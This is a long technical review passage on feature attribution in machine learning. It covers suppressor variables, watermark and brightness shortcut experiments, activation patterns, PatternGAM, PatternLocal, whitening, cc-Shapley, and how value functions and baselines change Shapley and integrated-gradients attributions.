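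The researchers also calculated R², the share of the variation in this measure that one factor explains. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation. Whether a network had trained on class-dependent or balanced watermarks explained only 2% or 3%. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

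Training explains between 8% and 31% of the variation when the networks trained without watermarks are included. All five methods also give the watermark significantly more importance in networks trained with class-dependent watermarks than in those trained with balanced ones. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark to a dog image raises the measure by 0.93 for a network that learned the shortcut and by 0.65 for a balanced one. But a developer usually has one network and no reference to compare it with, so she could not tell whether a value of 1.8 came from a shortcut. She could find out by testing the network on images with balanced watermarks, as the fall in AUROC shows.

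Every method assigns the watermark less importance in the balanced networks than in the networks trained without the watermark. If suppression were the main reason for the high attributions, the balanced networks should show the higher values, because a network may learn to subtract a balanced watermark from the picture, which makes the watermark a suppressor. Something other than suppression must therefore have the larger effect in this experiment.

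However, the watermark was probably a weak suppressor. On balanced test images, the networks trained with balanced watermarks reached an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.87 for those trained without watermarks, so learning to deal with the watermark improved AUROC by less than 0.02. In the earlier example with two normally distributed features, using the suppressor raised accuracy from 87% to 97%. The experiment shows that other influences can outweigh a weak suppressor, but not that they would outweigh a strong one.

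### Brightness and edges

The researchers call the larger influence salience, meaning that attributions follow whatever stands out in the test image. The watermark stands out because it has sharp edges and makes the picture brighter. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained new networks on the same images with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures and their edges are the same under either scale, and the networks classified them about equally well.

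With the reversed scale, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks and showed no clear change for the others. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present, as the Laplace filter does.

The choice of baseline can explain the reversal. Suppose a linear model gives a bright pixel, with a value of 0.9, a weight of w. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the pixel 0.9w. On the reversed scale, the pixel has a value of 0.1, and a model that computes the same output needs a weight of −w and a different constant, so the attribution becomes −0.1w. Its absolute size falls to a ninth, although the picture and the prediction are the same, because zero now represents white instead of black.

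Gradient SHAP also used a baseline of zero in these experiments, as relevance propagation always does implicitly. The attributions from these methods therefore depend on how far a pixel's value is from zero. "Salience" is a misleading name for this, since the watermark is equally visible under both scales. The researchers' explanation that the methods respond to edges and other visible structure fits better for deconvolution and LRP-αβ.

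A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images. The researchers took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-dependent version, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the class-dependent version again learned the shortcut, using brightness to predict the class. Their AUROC was 0.97 on class-dependent images but 0.64 on balanced ones, where a dark image was as likely to show a vehicle as an animal.

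In the class-dependent version, darkness indicates an animal as strongly as brightness indicates a vehicle. A method that measures how informative lightness is should therefore give it more importance in both dark and bright images than in normal ones. Instead, four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. This is again the expected result if the attribution grows with the distance from zero.

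Only deconvolution produced the desired result. For networks trained on the class-dependent version, it gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright images, and for the other networks it showed no noticeable difference. However, it failed to separate a shortcut from a harmless watermark in the first experiment.

### Whether the attributions describe the networks anyway

One objection is that the researchers should have checked the attributions against the network, not the data. This has some force even for the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images have a watermark, so the watermark changes their outputs, and a high attribution may correctly reflect that. The three kinds of network could respond to the watermark about equally strongly for different reasons. One uses it as evidence, another compensates for it,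 and the watermark disrupts the third's predictions. The R² values can't rule this out, because they relate the attributions to how the networks were trained, not to how much the watermark changed each prediction.

The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude that the attributions are largely independent of the model. The reversed colour scale is better evidence that the methods themselves affect the attributions, although that test also used new networks, which may have learned somewhat different functions. Despite the objection, a bright watermark in an attribution map does not show that a network has learned a shortcut if networks without the shortcut produce one too. This undermines the conclusion that many people drew from the horses and cars.

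Taking absolute values may also have hidden a difference between the networks. Suppose two pixels of the watermark have attributions of 5 and 5 in one network, and 5 and −5 in another. The absolute values add up to 10 in both, although the watermark pushes the first network towards "dog" and has no net effect on the second. A network that uses the watermark as a shortcut should be pushed in one direction fairly consistently, while in a balanced network the pushes might cancel. The researchers took absolute values to measure importance without favouring either class. Their result applies to maps that show only the size of each attribution, and signed sums over the watermark might separate the networks better.

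The watermark and lightness studies also tested only one standard type of convolutional network, with each method's default settings. The researchers chose these partly to stay close to the 2019 study, but other networks or settings could give different results. They also did not control what the cats and dogs looked like, and they acknowledge that the animals may have received at least as much attribution as the watermark.

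The older benchmarks have the opposite weakness, because they control everything but use artificial images. Smoothed noise makes the test harder for attribution methods by creating suppressors, while high-contrast shapes and lesions make it easier. Wilming and colleagues do not claim that their numbers hold for other data, and they recommend that people simulate realistic data for their own field before trusting a method. Stefan Haufe co-authored all these studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

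## Methods built to give suppressors no credit

Activation patterns, which performed very well on the 64-pixel linear benchmark, were designed for linear models, but several later methods extend them to non-linear ones. Two other approaches are to change the data before training and to use knowledge of causal relationships.

### Deriving the activation pattern

The weights of a linear model show how it combines the features into an output. An activation pattern shows how much each feature tends to rise when the output rises by one unit. To find out, one regresses each feature on the output, with all variables measured from their averages:

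xⱼ = aⱼ f(x) + error

Least squares gives aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) / Var(f(x)). Since f(x) is the sum of the terms wₖxₖ, its covariance with xⱼ is the sum of Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)wₖ over all features k. For all features at once,

a = Cov(x)·w / Var(f(x)),

where Cov(x) is the matrix of the features' variances and covariances. A feature's entry therefore depends on its own weight and on the weights of every feature correlated with it.

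In the Gaussian example, the optimal weights are 0.703 and −0.711. The variances of the features are 1.8 and 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. This gives

Cov(x₁, f) = 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.905

Cov(x₂, f) = 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0

The output has a variance of 0.636, so the pattern is 1.42 for x₁ and 0 for the suppressor, x₂. The zero is exact because the optimal output consists of the signal and the noise that x₂ could not remove, and x₂ is unrelated to both.

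The variance of 1.8 includes 1 from the signal and 0.8 from the noise. Wilming and colleagues print a formula that leaves out the signal's variance, which reduces the covariance for x₁ from 0.905 to 0.20. The suppressor gets zero with either formula, and for this optimal classifier the mistake changes only the scale of the pattern.

The weights of a least-squares regression are Cov(x)⁻¹·Cov(x, y), where y is the target. Multiplying them by Cov(x) gives Cov(x, y), the covariance of each feature with the target. This is why suppressors get zero, but it also means that anyone who has the targets can calculate the pattern, up to its scale, without the model.

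The cancellation is incomplete if the training penalises large weights. With a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error, the covariances become

Cov(xⱼ, f) = Cov(xⱼ, y) − λwⱼ

For a suppressor, the first term is zero but the second is not. With λ = 0.5 in the Gaussian example, the weights are 0.49 and −0.25, and the suppressor has a correlation of 0.30 with the output. The model subtracts too little of the noise, so some of it remains in the output.

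### Use in brain imaging

Brain researchers routinely use activation patterns, and the software package MNE-Python includes them. Yadav, Romero and colleagues used them in a 2026 preprint, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. They recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 28 adults who repeatedly chose between three pictures with different chances of a reward. Occasionally a new picture replaced a familiar one, so participants had to decide whether to explore the new option or exploit what they knew.

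Yadav and colleagues used a logistic regression at each moment to distinguish exploratory from exploitative choices based on activity across the whole cortex. They converted its weights into activation patterns because a decoder may give weight to a location that has no relevant signal if doing so cancels correlated noise. They then compared the absolute sizes of the patterns between brain regions.

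Their regression penalized squared weights, so the conversion may not have removed all the credit from noise-cancelling locations. They also fitted a separate encoding model at each location, and these models do not depend on the decoder.

### What an activation pattern cannot show

An activation pattern misses features that matter only in combination, such as the two bits in the exclusive-or example, because neither bit covaries with the output. It can also miss a single feature's effect if that effect is nonlinear. For example, if x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the output x² has no covariance with x, although x determines it completely.

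The pattern can also credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose f(x) = x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The covariance of x₂ with the output equals the variance of the output, so the pattern is 1 for both features, even though a developer could delete x₂ without retraining or changing any prediction. If x₁ is associated with the target, x₂ is too, so the statistical association property allows x₂ to receive credit. But the property does not allow credit for the suppressor in the Gaussian example, where a model that uses only x₁ still has a pattern value of 0.506/1.8 = 0.28 for that feature.

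Crediting a feature the model ignores is sometimes useful. An auditor who wants to compare a hiring model's average predictions for men and women can code sex as 0 or 1 and divide its covariance with the predictions by its variance. The result is exactly the difference between the two averages, even if sex is not an input.

### From linear models to curves and networks

Kindermans and colleagues introduced PatternNet and PatternAttribution in 2018 to extend the approach to deep neural networks. Both methods estimate a pattern for each unit from its inputs and output, and use these patterns when passing the explanation backwards through the layers. Because each pattern is fitted to a single unit, it may not remove noise that several units cancel together. According to Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, the two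 methods have shown weaknesses on the non-linear XAI-TRIS images.

PatternGAM, by Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, is for generalised additive models. Such a model has a separate curve for each feature and adds up their values:

g(predicted value) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

When the model predicts a probability, g is usually the log-odds. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features. People consider these models easy to interpret because they can plot each curve, but a suppressor's curve can be as steep as any other.

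The direct extension of an activation pattern replaces xⱼ with fⱼ(xⱼ) and calculates the covariance of fⱼ(xⱼ) with the output. This covariance is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the curve. PatternGAM therefore fits a logistic regression with fⱼ(xⱼ) as its only input and plots the new curve bⱼfⱼ(xⱼ) + dⱼ. Martin and Haufe summarise this as refitting each feature to the target by itself. A suppressor gets a slope bⱼ of zero, and therefore a flat curve, even if the original model was not optimal.

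Multiplying the input of an ordinary logistic regression by a constant doesn't change its predictions, because the fitted slope adjusts. PatternGAM therefore takes the shape of a curve from the model but its size from the data. A feature that barely affects the model's output can get a steep new curve if it predicts the target well by itself. A developer still needs the original curve to see how strongly the model responds to a feature.

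Clark and colleagues compare the two curves for a model that predicts deaths from hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database. One feature is a suppressor that is uninformative by itself. Another is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction. A third predicts death by itself but has no role in the joint model, and they label it an "indirect cause". The curves do not justify that label, since a feature that results from the illness could produce the same two curves.

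The original curves may not be unique either. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe several kinds of non-identifiability in additive models and advise restraint in calling such models interpretable. For example, if two features are exact copies, moving any part of one feature's curve to the other's leaves every prediction unchanged. PatternGAM cannot correct this because it starts from whichever curves training produced.

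Clark and colleagues report significant improvements on XAI-TRIS over popular attribution methods and over the usual reading of the curves. They scored the methods with a new version of the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one would have to move the attribution to match the correct answer. This version does not penalise a method for missing informative pixels, so the improvement is in giving less credit to uninformative ones.

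### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, explains single predictions of any model. It starts with a linear approximation around the input, from LIME or a similar method, whose weights are w. It then applies this approximation to the training data and regresses each feature on the approximation's output, giving more weight to cases near the input:

aⱼ = Cov_near(xⱼ, w·x) / (Var_near(w·x) + λ)

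The penalty λ stabilises the result when there are few nearby cases. For images, each feature is usually a patch of neighbouring pixels, which keeps the number of features manageable. Gjølbye and colleagues use the output of the approximation instead of the true target because they want to explain the model, not the task.

They illustrate the method with two independent signals s₁ and s₂ and a disturbance d:

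x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁s₂ is positive or negative. An optimal model can recover the product as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so x₃ only cancels the disturbance. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the slopes of this function are 1, 2 and 1, and a gradient gives the suppressor a quarter of the total attribution. If the disturbance has a variance of 1, the covariance of x₃ with the linear approximation is

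1 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 0,

and the pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0).

Gjølbye and colleagues claim that the suppressor gets zero attribution under any local weighting that treats all directions equally. However, their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which differ from those among nearby cases. Very close to a point, the weighted cases form a round cloud in which the features are uncorrelated, so the pattern is proportional to the original weights. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d are all normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a normal curve centred on the input sets the weights of the cases. The suppressor then gets 10% of the total attribution if the curve has a standard deviation of 1, and 21% if it has a standard deviation of 0.3.

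The suppressor's attribution approaches zero only as the neighbourhood becomes very wide. It was almost zero in a simulation by Gjølbye and colleagues. A wide neighbourhood is harmless here because the features have the same correlations everywhere, but in other data it could mix regions where the noise behaves differently.

In the same example, neither x₁ nor x₂ is associated with the class on its own, because their signals are informative only together. PatternLocal still credits both, because near a given point the output rises or falls with each of them. It therefore lacks the statistical association property, but it can find features that work only in combination, which an ordinary activation pattern for the whole model would miss.

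On XAI-TRIS images of 64 × 64 pixels, PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods in the exclusive-or task and in the task with moving shapes on independent noise. For moving shapes on smoothed noise, it still beat the other attribution methods, but two edge detectors that ignore the model did as well or better. In brain scans with artificial lesions, its explanations matched the lesions better than LIME's in the examples that Gjølbye and colleagues show. The published version adds a test on electrical brain recordings of imagined movements, and Gjølbye and colleagues call the explanations in that test physiologically plausible.

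The benchmark results are probably better than a user could expect in practice. For each dataset and model, the researchers tuned the settings of every method on validation images to bring the attributions as close as possible to the correct answer. The comparison between methods is fair, but users with real data have no correct answer to tune against.

PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each input, and a feature must mean roughly the same thing in every input. Standardised medical scans may meet the second requirement. In holiday photographs, the upper-left patch may show sky in one picture and a face in the next, so its covariance with the output means little.

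### Removing the correlations before training

A suppressor helps only because it is correlated with another feature, so one could remove the correlations before training the model. Whitening does this by replacing the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, each with a variance of 1. In their whitening study, Clark and colleagues tested four such transformations, and a related one called partial regression, with 16 attribution methods on small XAI-TRIS images.

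Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation, three closely related transformations, worked best. On average, they brought the scores on smoothed backgrounds almost up to those on independent noise. Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, and partial regression helped less. The improvement also varied between attribution methods and models.

Clark and colleagues also applied the five transformations to the two-feature Gaussian problem. Only partial regression gave the second feature a weight of zero. It replaces each feature with the part that the other cannot predict, which with the usual variances gives

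new x₁ = x₁ − 1.01x₂

new x₂ = x₂ − 0.28x₁

The new x₁ is the optimal classifier apart from its scale, so the new x₂ adds nothing. But the new x₂ contains some of the signal from x₁ and classifies 70% of cases correctly by itself. The feature with zero weight is therefore no longer the original suppressor, which is now mixed into the feature with all the weight. Clark and colleagues point out that with more than two features, the weight is generally not even zero.

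Sphering has the same trade-off. It changes the optimal weights from 0.70 and −0.71 to values in the ratio 0.82 to −0.32, so the second feature gets less credit. Sphering makes the features uncorrelated with equal variances, so the optimal linear weights are proportional to the features' covariances with the target, and a feature unrelated to the target gets no weight. The second feature still gets some weight because sphering mixes part of x₁ into it.

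An attribution to a whitened pixel is therefore an attribution to a mixture of pixels, and the researchers display it at the position of one of them. This can work well if the mixture is mostly that pixel. Clark and colleagues warn that explanations may get worse if the data contain more underlying signals than features, because whitening must then mix informative and uninformative parts. Whitening also requires training a new model, so it doesn't explain one already in use.

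### cc-Shapley and the breakfast example

Activation patterns are computed for each feature separately, so they avoid collider bias, the association that appears between two causes when their common effect is held fixed. Martin and Haufe wanted to keep the other features as context because some information exists only in combinations. Their method, causal context Shapley (cc-Shapley), redefines what it means for a context feature to be known.

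An ordinary Shapley value observes the context features. With cc-Shapley, one imagines setting them from outside, which cuts their links with whatever normally causes them. Causal inference writes this as do(S). The contribution of feature j in the context S is

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and cc-Shapley averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. The feature under study is still observed, because otherwise a symptom could never count as evidence for its disease.

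In the breakfast example, ordinary Shapley values made carbohydrates look protective because the food explained the patient's glucose reading of 135. If a doctor had instead set the patient's glucose to 135 with an infusion, the reading would carry no information about diabetes, and knowing about the breakfast would not help interpret it.

The table shows changes in the probability of diabetes, in percentage points. "Known" means observed for ordinary Shapley values and set from outside for cc-Shapley.

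| Contribution | Ordinary Shapley | cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose, by itself | +22 | +22 |
| Glucose, with carbohydrates known | −13 | −13 |
| Carbohydrates, by themselves | 0 | 0 |
| Carbohydrates, with glucose known | −35 | 0 |
| Average for glucose | +4 | +4 |
| Average for carbohydrates | −18 | 0 |

The second row is the same for both methods because nothing in the example causes the breakfast, so setting it and observing it are equally informative. The information about the breakfast still affects the result, but it now counts towards glucose's attribution.

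Many people choose Shapley values because they add up to the difference between a prediction and the average, and this correction gives up that property. The ordinary values add up to −13 percentage points, the change from the average risk of 15% to this patient's 2%. The cc-Shapley values add up to +4, although the patient's risk is below average. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values generally lack this property, and they think removing collider bias requires treating the feature and its context unequally.

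cc-Shapley provably gives a feature zero credit if no open path in the causal graph connects it to the target. The graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect, and a path is closed if two of its arrows point into the same variable, called a collider. The method therefore has the statistical association property as long as every independence in the data follows from the graph. This condition fails when the target is the exclusive-or of two bits. Setting one bit leaves the other informative, so both can get credit although neither has a marginal association with the target. cc-Shapley can therefore distinguish such features from a pure suppressor, which an activation pattern cannot do.

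In Martin and Haufe's other diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values make a high body-mass index look protective, but cc-Shapley shows the positive association that body-mass index has by itself.

Several earlier methods also combine Shapley values with causal knowledge, but most fail on the breakfast example. Do-Shapley also intervenes on the feature under study, and it gives both glucose and carbohydrates zero because neither causes diabetes here. Causal Shapley values explain the model's output, which both inputs do cause, and again give carbohydrates a negative value. Asymmetric Shapley values, if modified to explain the target, give carbohydrates zero and glucose credit. However, they can give zero to a feature that the target affects only through another feature, while crediting a feature that affects the target only through another feature.

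### Simulated causal models and protein data

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features and a target. In each model, they compared one feature's regression coefficient by itself with its coefficient when a second feature was the context. When the second feature acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, but setting it from outside left the coefficient almost unchanged.

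This supports the method's central step but does not test complete cc-Shapley values, which average over all contexts. The researchers estimated the causal graphs from the simulated data with DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that relies on linear relations, non-normal noise and no hidden common causes. The simulations met all three conditions, but real data may not.

One example uses real measurements of eight proteins in cells, with a causal graph from earlier research. The model predicts the level of the protein PKA from the other seven. Higher levels of PKC go with slightly higher levels of PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values are mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values keep the slight positive relation. For Jnk, the results of both methods resemble those from analyzing Jnk by itself.

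The graph connects PKC with PKA through several colliders, so collider bias is a plausible reason for the difference. But the correct attributions are unknown. Martin and Haufe judge the result partly by its agreement with the single-feature analysis, which they consider insufficient in general. They also calculated both kinds of value on data simulated from a causal model they fitted to the measurements, so the comparison depends on how well that model fits.

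### The price of causal context

Martin and Haufe's procedure fits two models for each combination of feature and context. With n features, each feature has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible contexts, so eight features give 1,024 combinations and 20 give more than ten million. Approximations might reduce this number, but Martin and Haufe did not study them. Images pose a further problem, because a pixel can represent different things in different pictures and so has no fixed place in a causal graph.

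The values also describe the target rather than any particular trained model. Martin and Haufe say that a model's output could replace the target, but that this alone would not remove collider bias from ordinary Shapley values.

The need for a causal graph is harder to avoid, because different graphs can fit the same data and give different attributions. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, and a target are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The features have correlations of 0.5 and 0.2 with the target, and 0.5 with each other. In one graph, x₂ causes the target and both cause x₁. Setting x₁ from outside then gives no information about the target, and a case with an average x₁ and an x₂ of 1 gets a cc-Shapley value of 0.20 for x₂. In another graph, x₁ causes x₂ and both cause the target. Setting x₁ is then equivalent to observing it, and the value for x₂ in the same case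 is 0.07. Both graphs fit the three correlations perfectly, so a larger sample could not show which value is right.

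## How choices inside a method change the attribution

Two causal graphs that fit the same data can give different cc-Shapley values. Similarly, an ordinary attribution method can often give different values for the same model and input, because it leaves some choices to the user.

### One function, several sets of Shapley values

In this example, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not depend on x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

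The Shapley values depend on the value function. Marginal expectations fill in the unknown features from the whole dataset, and conditional expectations fill them in from cases that share the known values. In this example, the two rules differ only when x₂ alone is known. The average of x₁ is 0 over the whole dataset but 0.9 among cases with x₂ = 1. The credit for x₂ is its average gain over the two possible orders:

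Marginal: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

Conditional: ½ × (0.9 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.45

So the attributions are (1, 0) under the first rule and (0.55, 0.45) under the second.

The 0.45 attributed to x₂ does not violate Shapley's axiom that a player who never adds anything gets zero. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the axiom applies to the value function, and the conditional value function changes when x₂ becomes known, even though f does not depend on x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) make the same point in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* and conclude that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless because there are many possible value functions. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the theorem still fixes the attributions once someone has chosen a value function.

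There are more than two rules to choose from. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal model of the features to calculate what the output would be if someone set the known features from outside. The attribution to x₂ then depends on whether x₂ causes x₁. Sundararajan and Najmi also examine the most literal conditional rule, which averages the output over training cases that match the known values exactly. With continuous measurements, a case usually matches only itself, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit.

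| Rule for unknown features | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal expectations | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional expectations | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Exact matches, none but the case itself | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even "marginal" has two meanings. Some programs draw all the unknown features together from one real case, and others draw each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi compare these for f = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), each feature gets 0.25 if the program draws them together and 0.375 if it draws them separately.

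### Unlikely inputs or unread features

Marginal expectations often evaluate the model on combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur. When x₁ is 1, real values of x₂ average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44. About 55% of the x₂ values the marginal rule draws are more than two of these standard deviations from 0.9, compared with 5% of real values.

This does no harm if f is exactly x₁, but a trained model can output anything where it had no training data. Suppose the model adds 10 to its output whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 2. That happens in about four of every million real cases, so on real data the new model almost always gives the same output as the old one. But the condition holds for 16% of the inputs that the marginal rule creates when x₁ = 1 is known. The marginal attributions at (1, 1) change from (1, 0) to (1.79, −0.79), while the conditional ones stay at (0.55,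 0.45).

Conditional expectations avoid such inputs, but they credit features the model never uses, and they have to be estimated. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the exact-match rule also credited the other seven. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical attributions. Counting nearby cases as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

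The conditional rule also depends on which features are on the list. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a feature C that is an exact copy of B. Suppose f = AB, where A and B are independent with a mean of zero, and each is 1 in the case at hand. If the list contains only A and B, each gets ½. If it also contains C, A gets ⅔ while B and C get ⅙ each. Adding the redundant feature increases A's credit even though the prediction is the same.

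Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a catch-22, and they advise against using Shapley values as importance measures except in narrow settings where the meaning is clear. They consider it inherently misleading to change some features of a case and run the model on the result. That claim is too strong in general, because someone who wants to know what happens if an applicant misreports one entry on a form is asking about exactly this kind of input.

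### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal expectations with a causal argument that separates a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. The real features may influence one another in unknown ways, but the entered numbers are the only causes of the output. Changing one entry doesn't change the others, so the remaining entries should be averaged over their unconditional distribution. Many papers therefore call marginal expectations "interventional", although the intervention changes only the program's inputs. The argument doesn't require a causal graph of the outside world. It is convincing if the question is how the program responds to its inputs, but it doesn't show that everyone should be asking that question.

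In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. For their first example, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default. They then set each applicant's features to the average one by one, starting with the feature that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when marginal values determined the order than when conditional values did.

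This result follows from the definitions, so it is weak evidence for the marginal rule. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds by wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), which is the feature's marginal Shapley value if the values explain the log-odds. Resetting the features with the largest values first therefore lowers the odds at least as fast as any other order. The experiment also doesn't show whether a borrower can change one feature without changing others.

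Their second example, on discovery, used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a Lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional rule spreads credit to correlated genes that the Lasso dropped. Marginal values also recovered more of the 40 genes when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. The advantage therefore came from sharing credit, which an analyst can also do by training a different model.

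"True to the data" is also an imprecise description of conditional Shapley values. They assign credit to a suppressor that has no association with the target, so they do not simply indicate which features carry information about the target.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for using only realistic inputs, meaning those on the data manifold, the region where real cases lie. In one test, they generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In normal cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. A model detected the outliers perfectly, and the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five largest attributions. With marginal expectations, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest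 noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The error rate was far lower with conditional expectations.

The marginal rule fails here because it fills in unknown features with values from other cases, which may have the opposite hidden bit. When the bits differ, the mixture looks like an outlier even if both original cases were normal. This is a serious defect for a user who wants to know what is unusual about a flagged case.

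Their other main example is less clear-cut. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero in the second network, while its conditional importance was similar in both. Frye and colleagues think the zero hides a bias. But as in the hiring example, an auditor may be asking about the entry for sex alone or about men and women as groups, and the zero is correct for the first question. The conditional value is also ambiguous, because it would assign importance to sex even in a model that never had access to it, as long as other features were correlated with sex.

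### Shuffling features

Permutation importance has the same difficulty, since shuffling one feature breaks its link with the others. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with sex and pregnancy as features. Shuffling either one would force the model to make predictions for pregnant men.

They measured the effect with simulated data in which the target is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features have the same weight, and the first two are correlated at 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the first two above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger weight. Linear models ranked all the features correctly.

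The difference comes from how the models extrapolate. A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts the average target of the training cases in the same box as the new case. If x₁ and x₂ are always similar, no training case has a high x₁ and a low x₂. A tree's prediction for such a case may be an average over cases in which both are high or both are low, depending on which feature the tree split on. The forest can therefore respond to x₂ in such cases even if the target depends only on x₁.

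Hooker and Mentch recommend redrawing the feature from its distribution given the others, or training a new model after dropping or shuffling it. In their simulation, these alternatives gave nearly the same ranking. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues also criticize free shuffling in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), and extend the criticism to SHAP. One of their methods converts each feature to a normal scale, shuffles only the part that the other features cannot predict, and converts the result back. They prove that this preserves the distribution of the features if their dependence follows a Gaussian copula.

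Restricting the shuffle also changes what the attribution measures, as Borgonovo and colleagues prove for a perfect model with squared error. If f = x₁ predicts the target perfectly and x₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₂, shuffling x₁ freely raises the squared error from 0 to 2. Shuffling it only among cases with the same x₂ raises the error to just 0.38, because x₂ predicts most of the variation in x₁. The model depends on x₁ alone in both calculations. The lower number measures the part of x₁ that x₂ can't predict, so it is not just a more accurate estimate of the higher one.

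However, a method can stay close to the data without crediting features the model doesn't read. Both kinds of shuffling give the unread x₂ zero, because every other feature, including x₁, keeps its actual value. Conditional Shapley values credit x₂ only because they also include the information x₂ provides when x₁ is unknown.

### The baseline

Integrated gradients needs no data distribution, but it needs a baseline. Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input, both features rise from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to each feature equals the value of the other, which averages ½ along the line, so the attributions are (½, ½). From the baseline (1, 0), x₁ never changes, so its attribution is 0, while x₂ rises by 1 at a constant slope of 1, so the attributions are (0, 1). From (2, 0), they are (−½, 1½). All three pairs sum to 1, which is the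 change in output from each baseline to the input, so checking the sum can't show which baseline is right.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline to match the reader's question. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could have the applicant's own age and differ only in features the applicant can change. Age then gets an attribution of zero, which is suitable for advising the applicant but not for assessing a complaint about age discrimination.

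Affine scale invariance requires that changing the units or zero point of a feature not change its attribution. Integrated gradients meets this requirement if the analyst converts the baseline along with the feature. The researchers in the watermark experiments reversed the colour scale without converting the baseline.

For the many applications with no obvious baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi offer an average over many baselines drawn from the data. Marginal Shapley values are already averages of this kind. The analyst no longer has to pick a single baseline but still has to choose the population. For f = x₁, an input of 1 gets an attribution of 1 if the population average is 0, and −1 if it is 2. Averaging also means that the model's output is compared with the average output across baselines instead of the output at one baseline. If the baselines for f = x₁x₂ have means of zero, unit variances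 and a correlation of 0.9, integrated gradients gives each feature only 0.05 at (1, 1), because the output there is 1 and the average output is already 0.9.

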